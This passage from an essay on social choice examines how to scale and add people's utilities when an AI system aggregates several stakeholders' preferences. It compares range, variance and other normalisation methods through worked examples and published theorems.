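In 1951, Kenneth Arrow called adding up 0-to-1 utilities "extremely unsatisfactory" because *dominated* options can affect the ranking, as Gonczarowski and Segev recall in *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2026). An option is dominated if some other option, or a lottery over the options, is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Gonczarowski and Segev's rule sets each person's scale by their best and worst undominated options. Under this rule, the steakhouse no longer affects the scale because X dominates it, so Y wins whether or not Z has a table.

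This repair works only against options that nobody would choose. Suppose Ann slightly prefers the steakhouse, Z, to X, and her scores are 1 for Z, 0.99 for X and 0 for Y. Z is now her favourite, so nothing dominates it. It still compresses the gap between Y and X for Ben and Cara, and X beats Y by 2.79 to 2. The cycles remain too, because if people disagree about two options, neither dominates the other, and Gonczarowski and Segev's rule is also a majority vote.

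Adding an item can even harm the only person who wants it. Aziz notes, citing a 2015 result by Sziklai and Segal-Halevi, that maximising the sum of normalised utilities conflicts with *resource monotonicity*, the requirement that nobody end up worse off when there is more to share. Suppose the clinic can give Mara and Idris a week off in July and a week off in August, and only one nurse can take each week. Later it acquires a parking space. The table shows what each item is worth to each nurse, and the value of several items is the sum of their values.

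| | Mara | Idris |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July week | 52 | 48 |
| August week | 48 | 52 |
| Parking space | 10 | 0 |

Each nurse's worst outcome is getting nothing and the best is getting everything. Before the parking space is added, getting everything is worth 100 to each of them. The July week scores 0.52 for Mara and 0.48 for Idris, so she gets July and he gets August. With the parking space, getting everything is worth 110 to Mara, and her score for July drops to 0.473, below Idris's. The highest total now gives both weeks to Idris and the parking space to Mara, who has lost a week worth 52 to her in exchange for a parking space worth 10.

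If the clinic had included the parking space in the scale from the beginning, Mara would have lost nothing when it acquired the space. But Idris would have had both weeks from the start, and a parking space the clinic didn't yet own would have left Mara with no week off.

### One scale for every menu

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer a *broad* normalisation, which uses the same scale for every decision. They take the terms *broad* and *narrow* from Sen. If each person's utilities keep the same multiplier for every decision, each option has the same total on every menu, so the system's choices can't form a cycle. An even more important reason, they think, is that a decision can matter more to one party than to another. Narrow methods hide such differences by making every decision equally important to everyone who has a preference.

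Their version divides each person's utilities by the average range of that person's utilities across the menus that might come up, with each menu weighted by its probability. Suppose that in half of all weeks the clinic needs one nurse by day and one in the evening, and in the other half one by day and one at night. On the scale from night shift to day shift, Mara's range is 0.2 in evening weeks and 1 in night weeks, which averages 0.6. Idris's ranges are 0.7 and 1, which average 0.85.

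| | Mara's stake | Idris's stake | Who works the day shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evening weeks | 0.2 / 0.6 = 0.33 | 0.7 / 0.85 = 0.82 | Idris |
| Night weeks | 1 / 0.6 = 1.67 | 1 / 0.85 = 1.18 | Mara |

Both nurses have an average stake of 1 per week, but more of Mara's stake falls in weeks when someone has to work at night. Scaling on the menu would produce a tie every week. Scaling over the whole setting would give Idris the day shift in evening weeks and produce a tie in night weeks.

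This method needs a probability for every menu. If the system revised those probabilities as it learned, the scale would shift, and Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord warn that it could then choose an option even though it could already predict that it would later rank another higher. They therefore use the agent's fundamental prior, the probabilities it assigns before it has any evidence. They admit that broad methods are much harder to apply, because we often have little idea where an option lies among all those that might arise. They reply that they are looking for a criterion of correct choice, not a procedure. The clinic's system needs a procedure, so somebody would have to list the menus and their probabilities, and the nurses could reasonably dispute both.

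### Two ways to weaken Arrow's conditions

Scaling on the menu satisfies IIA but violates menu independence, and scaling on the setting does the reverse. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, formalise this contrast in two theorems. They consider rules that take a menu and everyone's preferences over the whole setting, and return a ranking of the lotteries over that menu. The ranking must satisfy the expected-utility axioms, Strong Pareto and anonymity. No rule that meets these requirements satisfies both IIA and menu independence.

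Peitler and Schlag then weaken the two conditions one at a time, using the idea of a *comparable* option. An option is comparable to a set of others if each person finds it exactly as good as some lottery over that set. The lottery can differ from person to person. In the clinic's weekend example, agency staff are comparable to the other two options because all three nurses score agency staff between 0 and 1. Agency staff are not redundant in Dhillon and Mertens's sense, which requires the same lottery for everyone, because Mara would need a 70% chance of volunteers and Idris a 10% chance.

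For n people and a setting of at least 2n + 4 options, the theorems are as follows:

- Keep IIA, and require menu independence only when the options removed are comparable to those that remain. The only rule that meets all the requirements adds utilities scaled from 0 to 1 over the menu.
- Keep menu independence, and let the ranking of a menu depend on preferences over options outside it, except where people change their minds about options that are comparable to the rest of the setting before and after the change. The only rule that meets all the requirements adds utilities scaled from 0 to 1 over the setting.

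The steakhouse is not comparable to X and Y, because Ben and Cara like it less than both. Under the first theorem, adding it may therefore reverse the ranking of X and Y. Under the second, X beats Y whether or not the steakhouse is available. But suppose Ben and Cara come to dislike steakhouses less, so that each one's score for X falls from 0.9 to 0.4. Y then wins by 2 to 1.8, even when the steakhouse is closed.

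The proof of both theorems uses imaginary options that are each best for one person and worst for everyone else. Anonymity, with some help from the other conditions, implies that society is indifferent among these options, because exchanging two people's preferences has the same effect as exchanging two of the options. By Harsanyi's theorem, the social ranking is a weighted sum of people's utilities. Each imaginary option's total is the weight of the person it favours, so society's indifference means the weights are equal. Adding or removing comparable options can't change the weights, so the result extends to other menus.

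The size condition is mild for small groups. Two people need eight options, and the clinic's rota has nine plans. The weekend example has three nurses and only three options, but would need ten. A system with a million stakeholders needs at least 2,000,004 options. The condition could be only slightly weaker, because other rules also meet the requirements when there are fewer than 2n + 1 options. With so few options, people's preferences can combine so that every option is someone's sole favourite or sole least favourite. No option is then comparable to the rest, so the weakened conditions don't connect this combination of preferences with any other. Society could, for example, weight each person by the sum of their own scores. Gonczarowski and Segev mention that a variant of their axioms leads to relative utilitarianism for any number of people and options.

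Peitler and Schlag's theorems also cover people whose preferences are identical or exactly opposed, which Dhillon and Mertens's theorem does not. This is a real advance for a system with many like-minded users. But the theorems need a stronger premise, and Peitler and Schlag show that they fail if the premise refers to redundant options instead of comparable ones. Assuming that opinions about comparable options don't matter is very close to assuming that only the two ends of each person's scale matter. The theorems are therefore more useful for showing what follows from keeping one of Arrow's conditions than for defending the 0-to-1 scale against its rivals.

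### A price policy on two scales

Peitler and Schlag apply the setting scale to a monopolist that sells to students and adults and has no production costs. A policymaker must decide whether the firm may charge the two groups different prices. If it may, it charges students $20 and adults $35. Otherwise it charges everyone $30. Economists usually judge such a policy by consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they actually pay.

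| | Different prices | Single price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students' surplus | $10,000 | $2,500 |
| Adults' surplus | $61,250 | $80,000 |
| Total surplus | $71,250 | $82,500 |
| Each student's score | 0.25 | about 0.06 |
| Each adult's score | 0.25 | about 0.33 |

Total surplus is higher under the single price. The adults gain enough from it to compensate the students and still be better off, but in practice nobody makes them pay.

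To calculate the scores, Peitler and Schlag include in the setting every pair of prices that covers the cost of production. A group's surplus is lowest, at zero, when the price is so high that the group buys nothing. It is highest when the price is zero, at $40,000 for students and $245,000 for adults. The students' $10,000 and the adults' $61,250 are therefore each a quarter of the group's maximum. If the two groups are equally large, moving to the single price lowers the students' score by more than it raises the adults', so the policymaker should allow different prices.

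The number of buyers in each group matters here, though it doesn't for total surplus. On the setting scale, different prices rank higher if students make up more than about 29% of the buyers. If utilities were scaled on the menu instead, every student would score different prices 1 and every adult would score the single price 1. Different prices would then rank higher only if students were a majority, regardless of how much each group had to lose.

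### Why options outside the menu might matter

Peitler and Schlag think that IIA and menu independence both discard useful information. Their case against IIA comes from Pearce's *Individual and Social Welfare* (2021). Someone has to choose between x and y for five kindergarten children. Four prefer x and one prefers y, which seems to favour x. Then a messenger explains that the four would get 1,001 toys each under x and 1,000 under y, while the fifth has an illness that will kill her under x but not under y. No child's ranking has changed, but Pearce immediately switches to y.

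Pearce expects the objection that the messenger has described the options and not the preferences. So he gives another version, in which the first four children say they suppose x would be better and ask to go back to playing. The fifth says x would cause her a personal crisis and she would probably never recover. Here the news is about how much the children care, and it still counts in favour of y.

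Pearce acknowledges that with only two options, there are no others for IIA to exclude. He is arguing against the broader view that rankings are all we need to know about people. Peitler and Schlag make the case relevant to IIA by adding four options that are possible but not on the menu. In each, a different one of the first four children dies and every other child gets 1,001 toys. On the setting scale, x now scores 1 and y just below 1 for each of the first four children, because the bottom of each child's scale is that child's death. For the fifth, x scores 0 and y close to 1. So y wins by nearly 5 to 4, whereas on the menu scale x wins by 4 to 1.

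The result depends on which options Peitler and Schlag add. Suppose the setting contained, instead of the four deaths, only a plan that cures the fifth child and gives the others 999 toys each. If every toy is worth the same, y scores 0.5 for each of the first four children, and x wins by 4 to 3. The kindergarten case is a good reason to look beyond the menu, but the setting scale gives the right answer only if the setting includes something comparably bad for every child.

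Pearce wants to know what each option would be like for each child, and he treats rankings as evidence of this. If someone ranks many other options between x and y, that may be a clue that x and y are far apart for that person. Pearce quotes Sen's reservation that many options can fit into a small gap and that a large gap may be empty. He still argues that a rational observer who has only rankings will violate IIA.

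If we accept this argument, Ben's dislike of steak may be evidence of how much he cares about the choice between X and Y, but whether the steakhouse has a free table is not. Pearce's reasoning is therefore an objection to IIA but not to menu independence.

Peitler and Schlag cite a 1993 example from Sen against menu independence. A dinner guest takes nothing if there is only one apple in the fruit basket, but would take an apple if there were two. One can reply that taking the last apple and taking one of two apples are different options, so the guest's preferences are the same in both cases. But if the description of every option includes what else was on offer, no option ever appears on two menus, and menu independence no longer rules anything out. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord face a related difficulty, since on many moral views the value of an act depends on the alternatives. This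 is one of their reasons for not scaling over all conceivable options.

The apple example is a poor model for the restaurant case, because the guest's own preference depends on what is in the basket, whereas Ben prefers Y to X with or without a steakhouse. Bargaining offers a better defence of the menu scale, because a fair share of what people can achieve together depends on what they can achieve. On the setting scale, Idris gets the day shift whenever he and Mara compete over one day shift and one evening shift, since he always minds the evening more. Mara may feel that she should have an equal say in this week's rota. The menu scale gives her an equal say, and a coin toss can settle the resulting tie.

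### Choosing the reference set

Peitler and Schlag recommend the menu scale for bargaining, and for cases where nobody knows people's preferences outside the menu or where the setting puts no natural limits on utilities. They recommend the setting scale for public policy, where a government typically decides on one proposal after another and needs its decisions to be consistent over time. An AI system that works for the same people every day is more like the government than the bargainers.

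Yves Sprumont has proposed a rule in which the set of relevant outcomes is given in advance. Peitler and Schlag object that a planner could justify nearly any decision by tailoring this set to the case. This is hardly an exaggeration. The planner can reduce Ben's weight as much as they like by adding an imaginary option that is terrible enough for Ben but within everyone else's existing range. With enough such options, the planner can set the weights in any ratio, which is all the freedom that Harsanyi's theorem left open. Gonczarowski and Segev point out that every undominated option maximises the sum of utilities for some choice of everyone's utility functions, so the planner can make any undominated option win.

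Allowing only the menu and the setting as reference sets removes most of this freedom, but someone still has to decide what belongs to the setting. In the pricing example, suppose the policymaker leaves out prices above $35 because no firm would charge them. Students then need to make up about 35% of the buyers, instead of 29%, for different prices to win. In a town where they make up 32%, the policy depends on whether prices that nobody intends to charge count as possible.

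A setting is harder than a menu to adjust in favour of a particular result, because the people who run an AI system can define and publish it before anyone knows which decisions will come up. Ann can add a steakhouse to tonight's menu, but it is too late to add one to a list that the friends agreed last year.

But a published setting won't stay complete. When the clinic introduced its paid day off, Mara valued it at 2 on her old scale, where a night shift was 0 and a day shift 1. Suppose Idris valued it at 8 on his. If the clinic rescales so that the day off is 1 for both of them, the step from an evening to a day shift shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1 for Mara and from 0.7 to about 0.09 for Idris. Plan A now beats plan B, so Mara gets the day shift, even in weeks when nobody can take the day off. If the clinic keeps the old scales instead, Idris gets the day off whenever only one of them can have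 it, because it counts as 8 for him and 2 for Mara.

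## Other ways to set the scale

The paid day off could change the clinic's rota so much because range normalisation uses only each person's best and worst options. Several other methods also use the options in between, dividing each person's utilities by a number s that measures how spread out they are. In the formulas, E stands for the average over options drawn at random from the reference set.

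- Range: s = max u − min u.
- Maximum minus mean: s = max u − E[u].
- Mean minus minimum: s = E[u] − min u.
- Variance: s = √E[(u − E[u])²], the standard deviation. Dividing by it gives everyone a variance of 1.
- Mean absolute deviation from the median: s = E|u − m|, where m is the person's median utility.
- Mean absolute difference: s = E|u(X) − u(Y)|, where X and Y are two options drawn independently.

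Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord propose the last three in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. Mean minus minimum is Sen's alternative in another form, because if the worst of n options has a utility of 0 and all the utilities add up to 1, everyone's mean is 1/n above their minimum. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli mentioned maximum minus mean when he criticised a proposal to give competing moral theories equal ranges. Like Sen, he thought the range was an arbitrary choice.

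The choice of method matters only when people's utilities have different patterns. The AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong points out that if Idris's utilities are the same numbers as Mara's but attached to different options, every method treats the two alike.

Suppose two flatmates, Lena and Omar, let an AI system choose their dinner from ten recipes. Lena wants a meal without meat and doesn't care which. Omar loves the lamb stew, hates the mushroom risotto and thinks the rest are average.

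| | Number of recipes | Lena | Omar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vegetable curries | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mushroom risotto | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Meat pies | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Lamb stew | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The choice is between a curry and the stew. Before the system divides by s, Lena's utility is 1 higher for the curry and Omar's is 0.5 higher for the stew.

| Method | s for Lena | s for Omar | Lena's stake | Omar's stake | Dinner |
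| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Range | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Curry |
| Maximum minus mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | Curry |
| Mean minus minimum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | Curry |
| Variance | 0.5 | 0.22 | 2 | 2.24 | Stew |
| Mean absolute difference | 0.5 | 0.18 | 2 | 2.78 | Stew |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2 | 5 | Stew |

Most of Omar's utilities are near the middle of his range, so the last three methods measure little spread and stretch his scale. Variance stretches it the least of the three, because squaring gives his two extreme recipes more influence on s.

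### Where the probabilities come from

Every method except range normalisation needs a probability for each option. In the table, each recipe has a probability of 1/10, which is simple but makes the result depend on how somebody divided the list. The system could instead use its current beliefs about which options will come up, or it could use the fundamental prior. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer the fundamental prior because it doesn't change as the agent learns. They leave open whether a person's fundamental prior is just a psychological fact or is constrained by rational principles. Either way, the designers of an AI system would have to decide which prior to build in.

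Stakeholders also have their own priors, which may differ. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reply that this is not a new problem, since anyone who combines the preferences of people with different beliefs has to settle on one set of probabilities anyway. That's true, but range normalisation uses those probabilities only to predict what each option will lead to, while variance normalisation also uses them to determine how much each person counts. Omar might accept all of the system's forecasts and still object to losing influence because the system expects lamb stew to come up often.

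*Intertheoretic utility comparison* is Armstrong's own account of these methods, which he worked on with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord. He normalises over an agent's possible policies and suggests that each policy's probability could depend on its complexity, or that all policies could be equally likely. One commenter would rather pick a moral theory at random and take the policy it ranks highest. Applied to people, this would give a probability only to options that are somebody's favourite, so an option nobody wants could not affect the scale. But each person's weight would then depend on what everyone else likes.

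But the probabilities also limit the effect of far-fetched options. A commenter on Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* worries that someone could rig the result by adding impossible outcomes, much as the planner could reduce Ben's weight with imaginary options. Suppose a person's utilities have a standard deviation of 1, and somebody adds an outcome 100 points below the person's average. The range grows to at least 100, however improbable the outcome is. If its probability is one in a million, the variance rises only from 1 to about 1.01. This protection fails if whoever adds the outcome can also choose its probability.

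Variance is also easier to estimate than the range when there are too many options to list. A system can draw a few thousand options at random and calculate the variance of their utilities, but such a sample will usually miss the best and worst options, which determine the range. Another commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* gives this as a reason to prefer some form of variance. For some unbounded utility functions, however, the variance is infinite.

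Another proposal from the same discussion gives everyone's utility function the same slope in money, so that one more dollar counts equally for each person. It needs no probabilities over options. Adding up consumer surplus, as in the pricing example, does much the same thing. The method gives pathological results for someone who hardly cares about money, so the commenter who proposed it suggests using a small share of a broad basket of resources instead. He also noticed a worse problem, which is that people with less money usually gain more from the next dollar, so equalising that gain shrinks their weight. The system then spends less on them, which shrinks their weight further.

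### Equal say

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord judge the methods by whether they give *equal say*. They write mainly about a person who is unsure which moral theory is right and has some credence, or degree of belief, in each. A method gives equal say if theories with equal credence have equal influence over that person's decisions. When the system combines people's preferences instead, the share of stakeholders with a given utility function replaces credence.

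They illustrate the need for such a principle with two versions of utilitarianism. Total utilitarianism adds up everyone's wellbeing, while average utilitarianism divides that total by the number of people. One seemingly natural way to put them on a common scale is to treat them as agreeing about worlds that contain one person. Because the real world has billions of people, far more would then be at stake under total utilitarianism in almost every decision that affects population size, and it would prevail even with a much lower credence. If we treat the two theories as agreeing about worlds with 10^100 people instead, average utilitarianism prevails almost every time.

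Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord compare how the methods treat views with different patterns. Suppose one person finds nine of ten options equally good and the tenth much worse, while another finds nine equally bad and the tenth much better. Each pattern is the other turned upside down, so the step from bad to good should presumably count the same for both people. It does under four of the methods. Under maximum minus mean, s is 0.1 for the first person and 0.9 for the second, so the first person gets nine times the weight of the second. Under mean minus minimum, the second person gets nine times the weight of the first.

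Armstrong nevertheless finds maximum minus mean the most appealing method. He sees an agent's job as improving on a random policy until it reaches the best possible outcome, and s measures that improvement. The minimum, by contrast, is a disaster that a competent agent would never bring about, and Armstrong suspects that a scale based on it invites extortion. This is at least some reason to treat the maximum and minimum differently. But he later noted, in *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, that it isn't clear what counts as a random policy.

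The main test for range normalisation compares a view that sorts nearly all options into two groups with one that has a few extremes and little difference between the rest. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord imagine Sophie, who has 1% credence in a theory that forbids all lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism in which value ranges from that of ten billion lives of agony to that of ten billion happy lives. A murderer comes to the door, and Sophie can save her family by lying. On the 0-to-1 scale, lying is as bad according to the first theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is according to the second. Under range normalisation, Sophie should therefore tell the truth, even if her credence in the first theory were only 0.000001%. Variance normalisation and the two methods based on absolute differences avoid much of this problem by shrinking the two-group view's utilities relative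 to the other's.

The case for equal influence is stronger for people than for theories. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord discuss the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, so a theory on which little is at stake should count for little. With stakeholders, fairness is a good reason to equalise influence.

The test cases, though, are less convincing when applied to people. Lena is a two-group stakeholder and Omar has a few extremes, so variance normalisation favours Omar. Sophie's case seems absurd because a theory she hardly believes controls everything she does, whereas Lena is one of two people at the table. Whether Lena's weight should shrink seems to depend on how much she minds eating meat. Her utilities don't show how strongly she feels, and neither did the nurses'.

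### Equal distance from indifference

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord also give two formal arguments. The first starts from a *uniform* utility function, which assigns every option the same number. A person with this function has no influence on how the sum ranks the options. People have more influence the further their normalised functions are from uniform, so giving everyone equal influence means placing all their normalised functions at the same distance from uniform.

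With ten recipes, a utility function is a list of ten numbers, which we can treat as a point in ten-dimensional space. The uniform functions form a line in this space. We can normalise by putting everyone's utility function at the same distance from this line, and the resulting normalisation depends on how we measure distance.

- For ordinary Euclidean distance, we square the differences between two functions, add them up and take the square root. The nearest uniform function is then at the person's mean, and the distance is the standard deviation times √n, where n is the number of options. The article's proof leaves out the factor √n, but this does no harm because the factor is the same for everyone. Equal distances require variance normalisation.
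- If we add up the absolute differences, the nearest uniform function is at the median. Equal distances require equal mean absolute deviations from the median.
- If only the largest difference counts, the nearest uniform function is halfway between the person's maximum and minimum, and the distance is half the range. Equal distances require range normalisation.

For the utilities in the first dinner table, Lena's and Omar's distances are 1.58 and 0.71 by the first measure, 5 and 1 by the second, and 0.5 each by the third. Maximum minus mean and mean minus minimum don't correspond to any such measure, because turning a utility function upside down doesn't change its distance from the line.

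Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord lean towards Euclidean distance because it is the only one of these measures that treats all directions in the space equally, though they admit that their preference is partly a matter of mathematical taste. The choice of measure also determines how much say different changes use up, and fairness gives us no reason to prefer one of these exchange rates over another. Suppose someone starts from a uniform function over the ten recipes. Under Euclidean distance, raising one recipe by 1 uses up as much say as raising four recipes by about 0.61 each. The equivalent figure is 0.25 each if we add absolute differences, and 1 each if only the largest difference counts.

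### Equal chances of making a difference

The second argument uses the concept of voting power, the probability that one person's vote decides an election when nobody knows how the others will vote. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord ask what happens if a few more people with the same utility function join a large group.

Suppose the newcomers prefer B to A. They change the result between the two only if A is ahead by less than the gap they add in favour of B. When the newcomers are a tiny part of the group, the probability of this is proportional to their normalised utility gap between A and B. Averaged over all pairs of options, their voting power is therefore proportional to the mean absolute difference in utility between two random options. Normalising by that difference gives everyone equal voting power.

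But people also care which decisions they change. The newcomers' chance of deciding between A and B and their gain from doing so are both proportional to the gap in utility between the two options, so multiplying them gives the gap squared. The average squared gap between two random options is twice the variance, so variance normalisation gives everyone the same expected gain. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord find this version more natural. Since Euclidean distance also leads to variance, they tentatively conclude that variance normalisation is the best statistical method.

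The second version measures gains in the same normalised units that it is supposed to justify. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord do this deliberately, because utilities have no units of their own, but the gains are therefore equal only on the variance scale. If the system chose dinners by variance-normalised totals and we measured the gains on the 0-to-1 scale, Lena would expect to gain more than twice as much from a small increase in her numbers as Omar would from the same increase in his.

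Both versions also assume ignorance about everyone else. Each option must be as likely as any other to be popular, and the presence of one option on the menu must not indicate which others are there. These assumptions fail for an AI system that has worked for the same people for a year, because it has evidence about which options are popular and which tend to appear together.

Once the system knows what people want, equal scales can leave some of them with no influence. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) consider groups that choose a fixed formula and use it repeatedly to rank items. Each item has several numerical features, and each voter has a weight for every feature. A voter's weights form an arrow, which is scaled to a length of 1. If the items' features are equally likely to point in any direction, everyone's scores then have the same variance, and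 averaging the arrows amounts to adding variance-normalised utilities. Suppose 60% of voters have one arrow and 40% have its opposite. The average points the same way as the majority's arrow, as it would with a 51% to 49% split, so the resulting ranking disagrees with the minority about every pair of items.

Range normalisation would do no better, since the two groups' utilities are mirror images, so each member of the minority already has as much weight as anyone else but never gets their way. Baharav and colleagues propose the *angular mean*, which minimises the average squared angle to the voters' arrows. They prove that, for items of this kind, each group in the long run agrees with a share of the pairwise rankings at least as large as its share of the voters. In the example, the chosen arrow lies 72 degrees from the majority's and 108 degrees from the minority's, so the groups agree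 with 60% and 40% of the rankings. On three datasets of real preferences, people agreed so much that every rule Baharav and colleagues tested was proportional enough. The angular mean clearly beat the ordinary average only after they selected data with more disagreement.

### Duplicates and irrelevant details

Lena and Omar are each indifferent among the four vegetable curries, and among the four meat pies. Suppose the system removes three of each. Lena's standard deviation is still 0.5, but Omar's rises from 0.22 to 0.35. Under variance normalisation, Lena's stake is still 2 and Omar's falls from 2.24 to 1.41, so the flatmates now eat curry. This happens even though neither flatmate's preferences have changed and every kind of dinner is still available.

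If there are k recipes for curry and k for pie, Omar's stake is √(k + 1). The choice is therefore curry if k is 1 or 2, a tie between curry and stew if k is 3, and stew if k is 4 or more. Mean absolute difference also switches to curry when the duplicate recipes are removed, and mean absolute deviation from the median gives a tie. Range normalisation picks curry with or without the duplicates.

These methods violate a condition that Armstrong calls *cloning indifference* in *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory*. It requires that when two strategies are equally good according to every utility function, removing one of them leaves the result unchanged. Of the methods he compares, only range normalisation satisfies it. Maximum minus mean and mean minus minimum seem unaffected in the dinner example only because the system removed as many curries as pies. If it removes three pies and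 no curries, Lena's maximum minus her mean falls from 0.5 to 0.29, which increases her weight.

Supporters of variance can reply that an option should count according to its probability, not the number of times it appears on a list. If a curry has a probability of 0.4, it shouldn't matter whether the recipe book has one recipe for it or forty. But then the flatmates would have to agree on the probabilities before choosing dinner, because the result depends on them. If curries and pies are equally likely, Omar gets his stew when their combined probability is above 75%, and Lena gets her curry when it is lower.

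Details that nobody cares about raise a related problem. Suppose the system chooses the music on half of all evenings and the heating on the other half. Only Lena cares about the music, and only Omar cares about the heating. Each choice has two options, worth 0 and 1 to the person who cares. A policy consists of one option for each kind of evening, so there are four policies. If they are equally likely, Lena's and Omar's expected utilities both have a standard deviation of 0.25.

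Now an update lets the system check whether the moon is out before it sets the heating. The moon is out on half the evenings, and neither flatmate cares whether it is. A policy can now choose the heating separately for evenings with and without a moon, which makes eight policies. Four of them suit Omar on only half the evenings, so more of his expected utilities fall in the middle, and his standard deviation drops to 0.18. Variance normalisation therefore raises his weight relative to Lena's by 41%. Range normalisation doesn't, because his best and worst policies have the same expected utilities for him as before.

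In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong calls this failure a big worry. A system that uses variance has to take account of the colour of the ink in a proposal or the exact shade of a distant star, even if no utility function depends on them. He describes range normalisation as the dumbest method but concludes that it has the best formal properties. I think this sensitivity to irrelevant detail is the strongest objection so far to using variance in an AI system. If engineers made the system record more detail, they would shift influence between its users, and probably nobody would notice.

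Variance normalisation doesn't solve the steakhouse problem either, because removing an option that nobody wants can change how the others compare. *Interpersonal and intrapersonal utility comparisons* gives an example in which one person's utilities for X, Y and Z are 0, 1 and 3, and another's are 0, 2 and 1. Under variance normalisation, Z beats Y by 3.63 to 3.25. If X, which both people rank last, turns out to be impossible, Y and Z tie.

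### Exaggerated reports

Stakeholders, unlike moral theories, can misreport their utilities. According to Armstrong, every normalised sum sometimes gives them a reason to do so. Which misreports would benefit them depends on the normalisation method.

Under range normalisation, people gain by reporting only the two ends of the scale. Abram Demski (2020), in *Comparing Utilities*, describes the best strategy as choosing a threshold, then scoring everything above it 1 and everything below it 0. Range voting then becomes *approval voting*, in which people mark the options they accept. This strategy follows from the argument about voting power. Suppose Omar thinks that any two options are equally likely to be in a close race. Raising his score for an option helps it against all the others, which benefits him on balance if he likes it better than average. He should therefore give 1 to every option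 he likes better than average and 0 to every option he likes less.

Demski points out that if people can't misreport their preferences, they have a reason to change themselves so that they really have such extreme preferences. He suggests that political outrage and black-and-white thinking might be real-life parallels.

Variance normalisation discourages exaggeration. If Omar reports more extreme numbers, his variance rises and the system shrinks all his utilities to compensate. Demski writes that the method gives no reason to lie if everyone shares the same beliefs about how likely the various outcomes are. To sketch why, suppose Omar is one person in a large group, the probability of a close race between two options is proportional to the product of their probabilities, and the system uses the same probabilities to calculate variance. Omar's expected gain is then proportional to the covariance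 between his report and his true utilities, which measures how closely they move together. Among reports with the same variance, the covariance is highest when the report matches his true utilities, apart from the choice of scale, so honesty is his best strategy. But if Omar has his own view of which options are serious contenders, he does better to report larger differences between those options and smaller differences elsewhere.

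Jameson Quinn, a voting theorist, gave Demski two reasons to distrust variance normalisation. First, Quinn argued that people's beliefs about election outcomes differ widely, and that the method encourages especially harmful strategic voting when they do. Second, he argued that a voting method should be judged by how good its results are for people, not by whether it makes them honest. Demski says he didn't fully follow Quinn's justification.

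Variance normalisation could lead a group to reject the option everyone likes best. Suppose a large group has ten options and everybody likes C best, but they all wrongly believe that only A and B have a chance. Under variance normalisation, any support for C leaves less variance for separating A and B. So each person puts A and B at opposite extremes and leaves C in the middle with the other options. If most people prefer A to B, A wins, though everyone would rather have C. Under range normalisation, people can give full marks to both C and their favourite of A and B without losing any influence over the choice between A and B. If they do, C wins.

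Demski came to think that range normalisation is probably better in practice, because approval voting is quite a good method. Pivato (2016), in *Asymptotic utilitarianism in scoring rules*, offers some support. He proves that in a large enough population whose utilities follow certain statistical regularities, approval voting very probably selects the option with the highest total utility. This gives some reassurance for a system with a million users, but not for a case as small as Lena and Omar's.

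## Utilities with no upper or lower limit

Every normalisation method so far divides a person's utilities by a finite number, such as their range or standard deviation. Some preferences don't give such a number. A person's utilities may approach a limit that no option reaches, include an infinite value, or all be finite but unbounded.

Utilities that approach a limit without reaching it cause little trouble. Suppose a café has to close before midnight, and one of its regulars wants it to close as late as possible. The regular has no best option, because there is always a later permitted closing time. But the utilities stay below the value of closing at midnight and come as close to it as we like, so the system can give midnight a score of 1 and measure the permitted times against it. In general, the system can replace the maximum with the *supremum*, the lowest number that none of the utilities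 exceeds, and the minimum with the *infimum*, the highest number that none of them falls below. If everyone wants the café to stay open late, no closing time has the highest total, but the system can choose one within a minute of midnight.

Peitler and Schlag prove that this works for the menu scale when there are infinitely many options. Their theorem for finite menus requires comparable options, but midnight isn't comparable to the earlier times, because the regular prefers it to every lottery over them. Peitler and Schlag therefore use a weaker condition, *approximate comparability*. An option meets this condition if, for each person, mixing it with an arbitrarily small chance of some lottery over the other options gives a result exactly as good as another lottery over those options. Midnight meets it, because even a one-in-a-million chance of closing earlier is slightly worse for the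 regular than midnight for certain, and some lottery over late closing times before midnight is exactly as good as that mixture. If we weaken menu independence to match and keep the other requirements, the only possible rule adds utilities scaled so that each person's infimum on the menu is 0 and supremum is 1.

The theorem covers only people who have a best and a worst option in the whole setting. The regular qualifies if the setting includes midnight, even if midnight isn't on the menu. The restriction excludes people whose utilities have no limit and people whose utilities approach a limit that no option in the setting reaches, although suprema would give the second group a scale too. Peitler and Schlag recommend the menu scale for settings that put no natural limits on utilities, but their proof doesn't extend to those settings.

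Infinite values cause further problems. *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs, 2020) describes Maggie, who prefers the aquarium to the park and the park to staying at home. She would give up a certain trip to the park for any chance of the aquarium, however small. This breaks the continuity axiom, so no ordinary utility function represents her preferences. If the system scores home 0 and the aquarium 1, the park's score must be lower than every positive number, which leaves only 0. Maggie's scores then have no effect on the choice between the park and home, even though she prefers the park. Scoring the aquarium ∞ doesn't help, because half of ∞ is still ∞, so Maggie would appear indifferent between a certain visit and an even chance of one.

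*Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries* (Russell, 2020) represents preferences like Maggie's by lists of bounded numbers, ordered like words in a dictionary, so that a later number matters only when the earlier ones tie. Maggie's list has the probability of the aquarium first and the probability of the park second. Suppose the system also has to add her brother's utilities, and he has no infinite values. If his numbers go in first place, Maggie's preference for the park over home can only break ties. If they go in second place, the slightest chance of the aquarium for Maggie outweighs anything he wants.

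### Cutting off the scale

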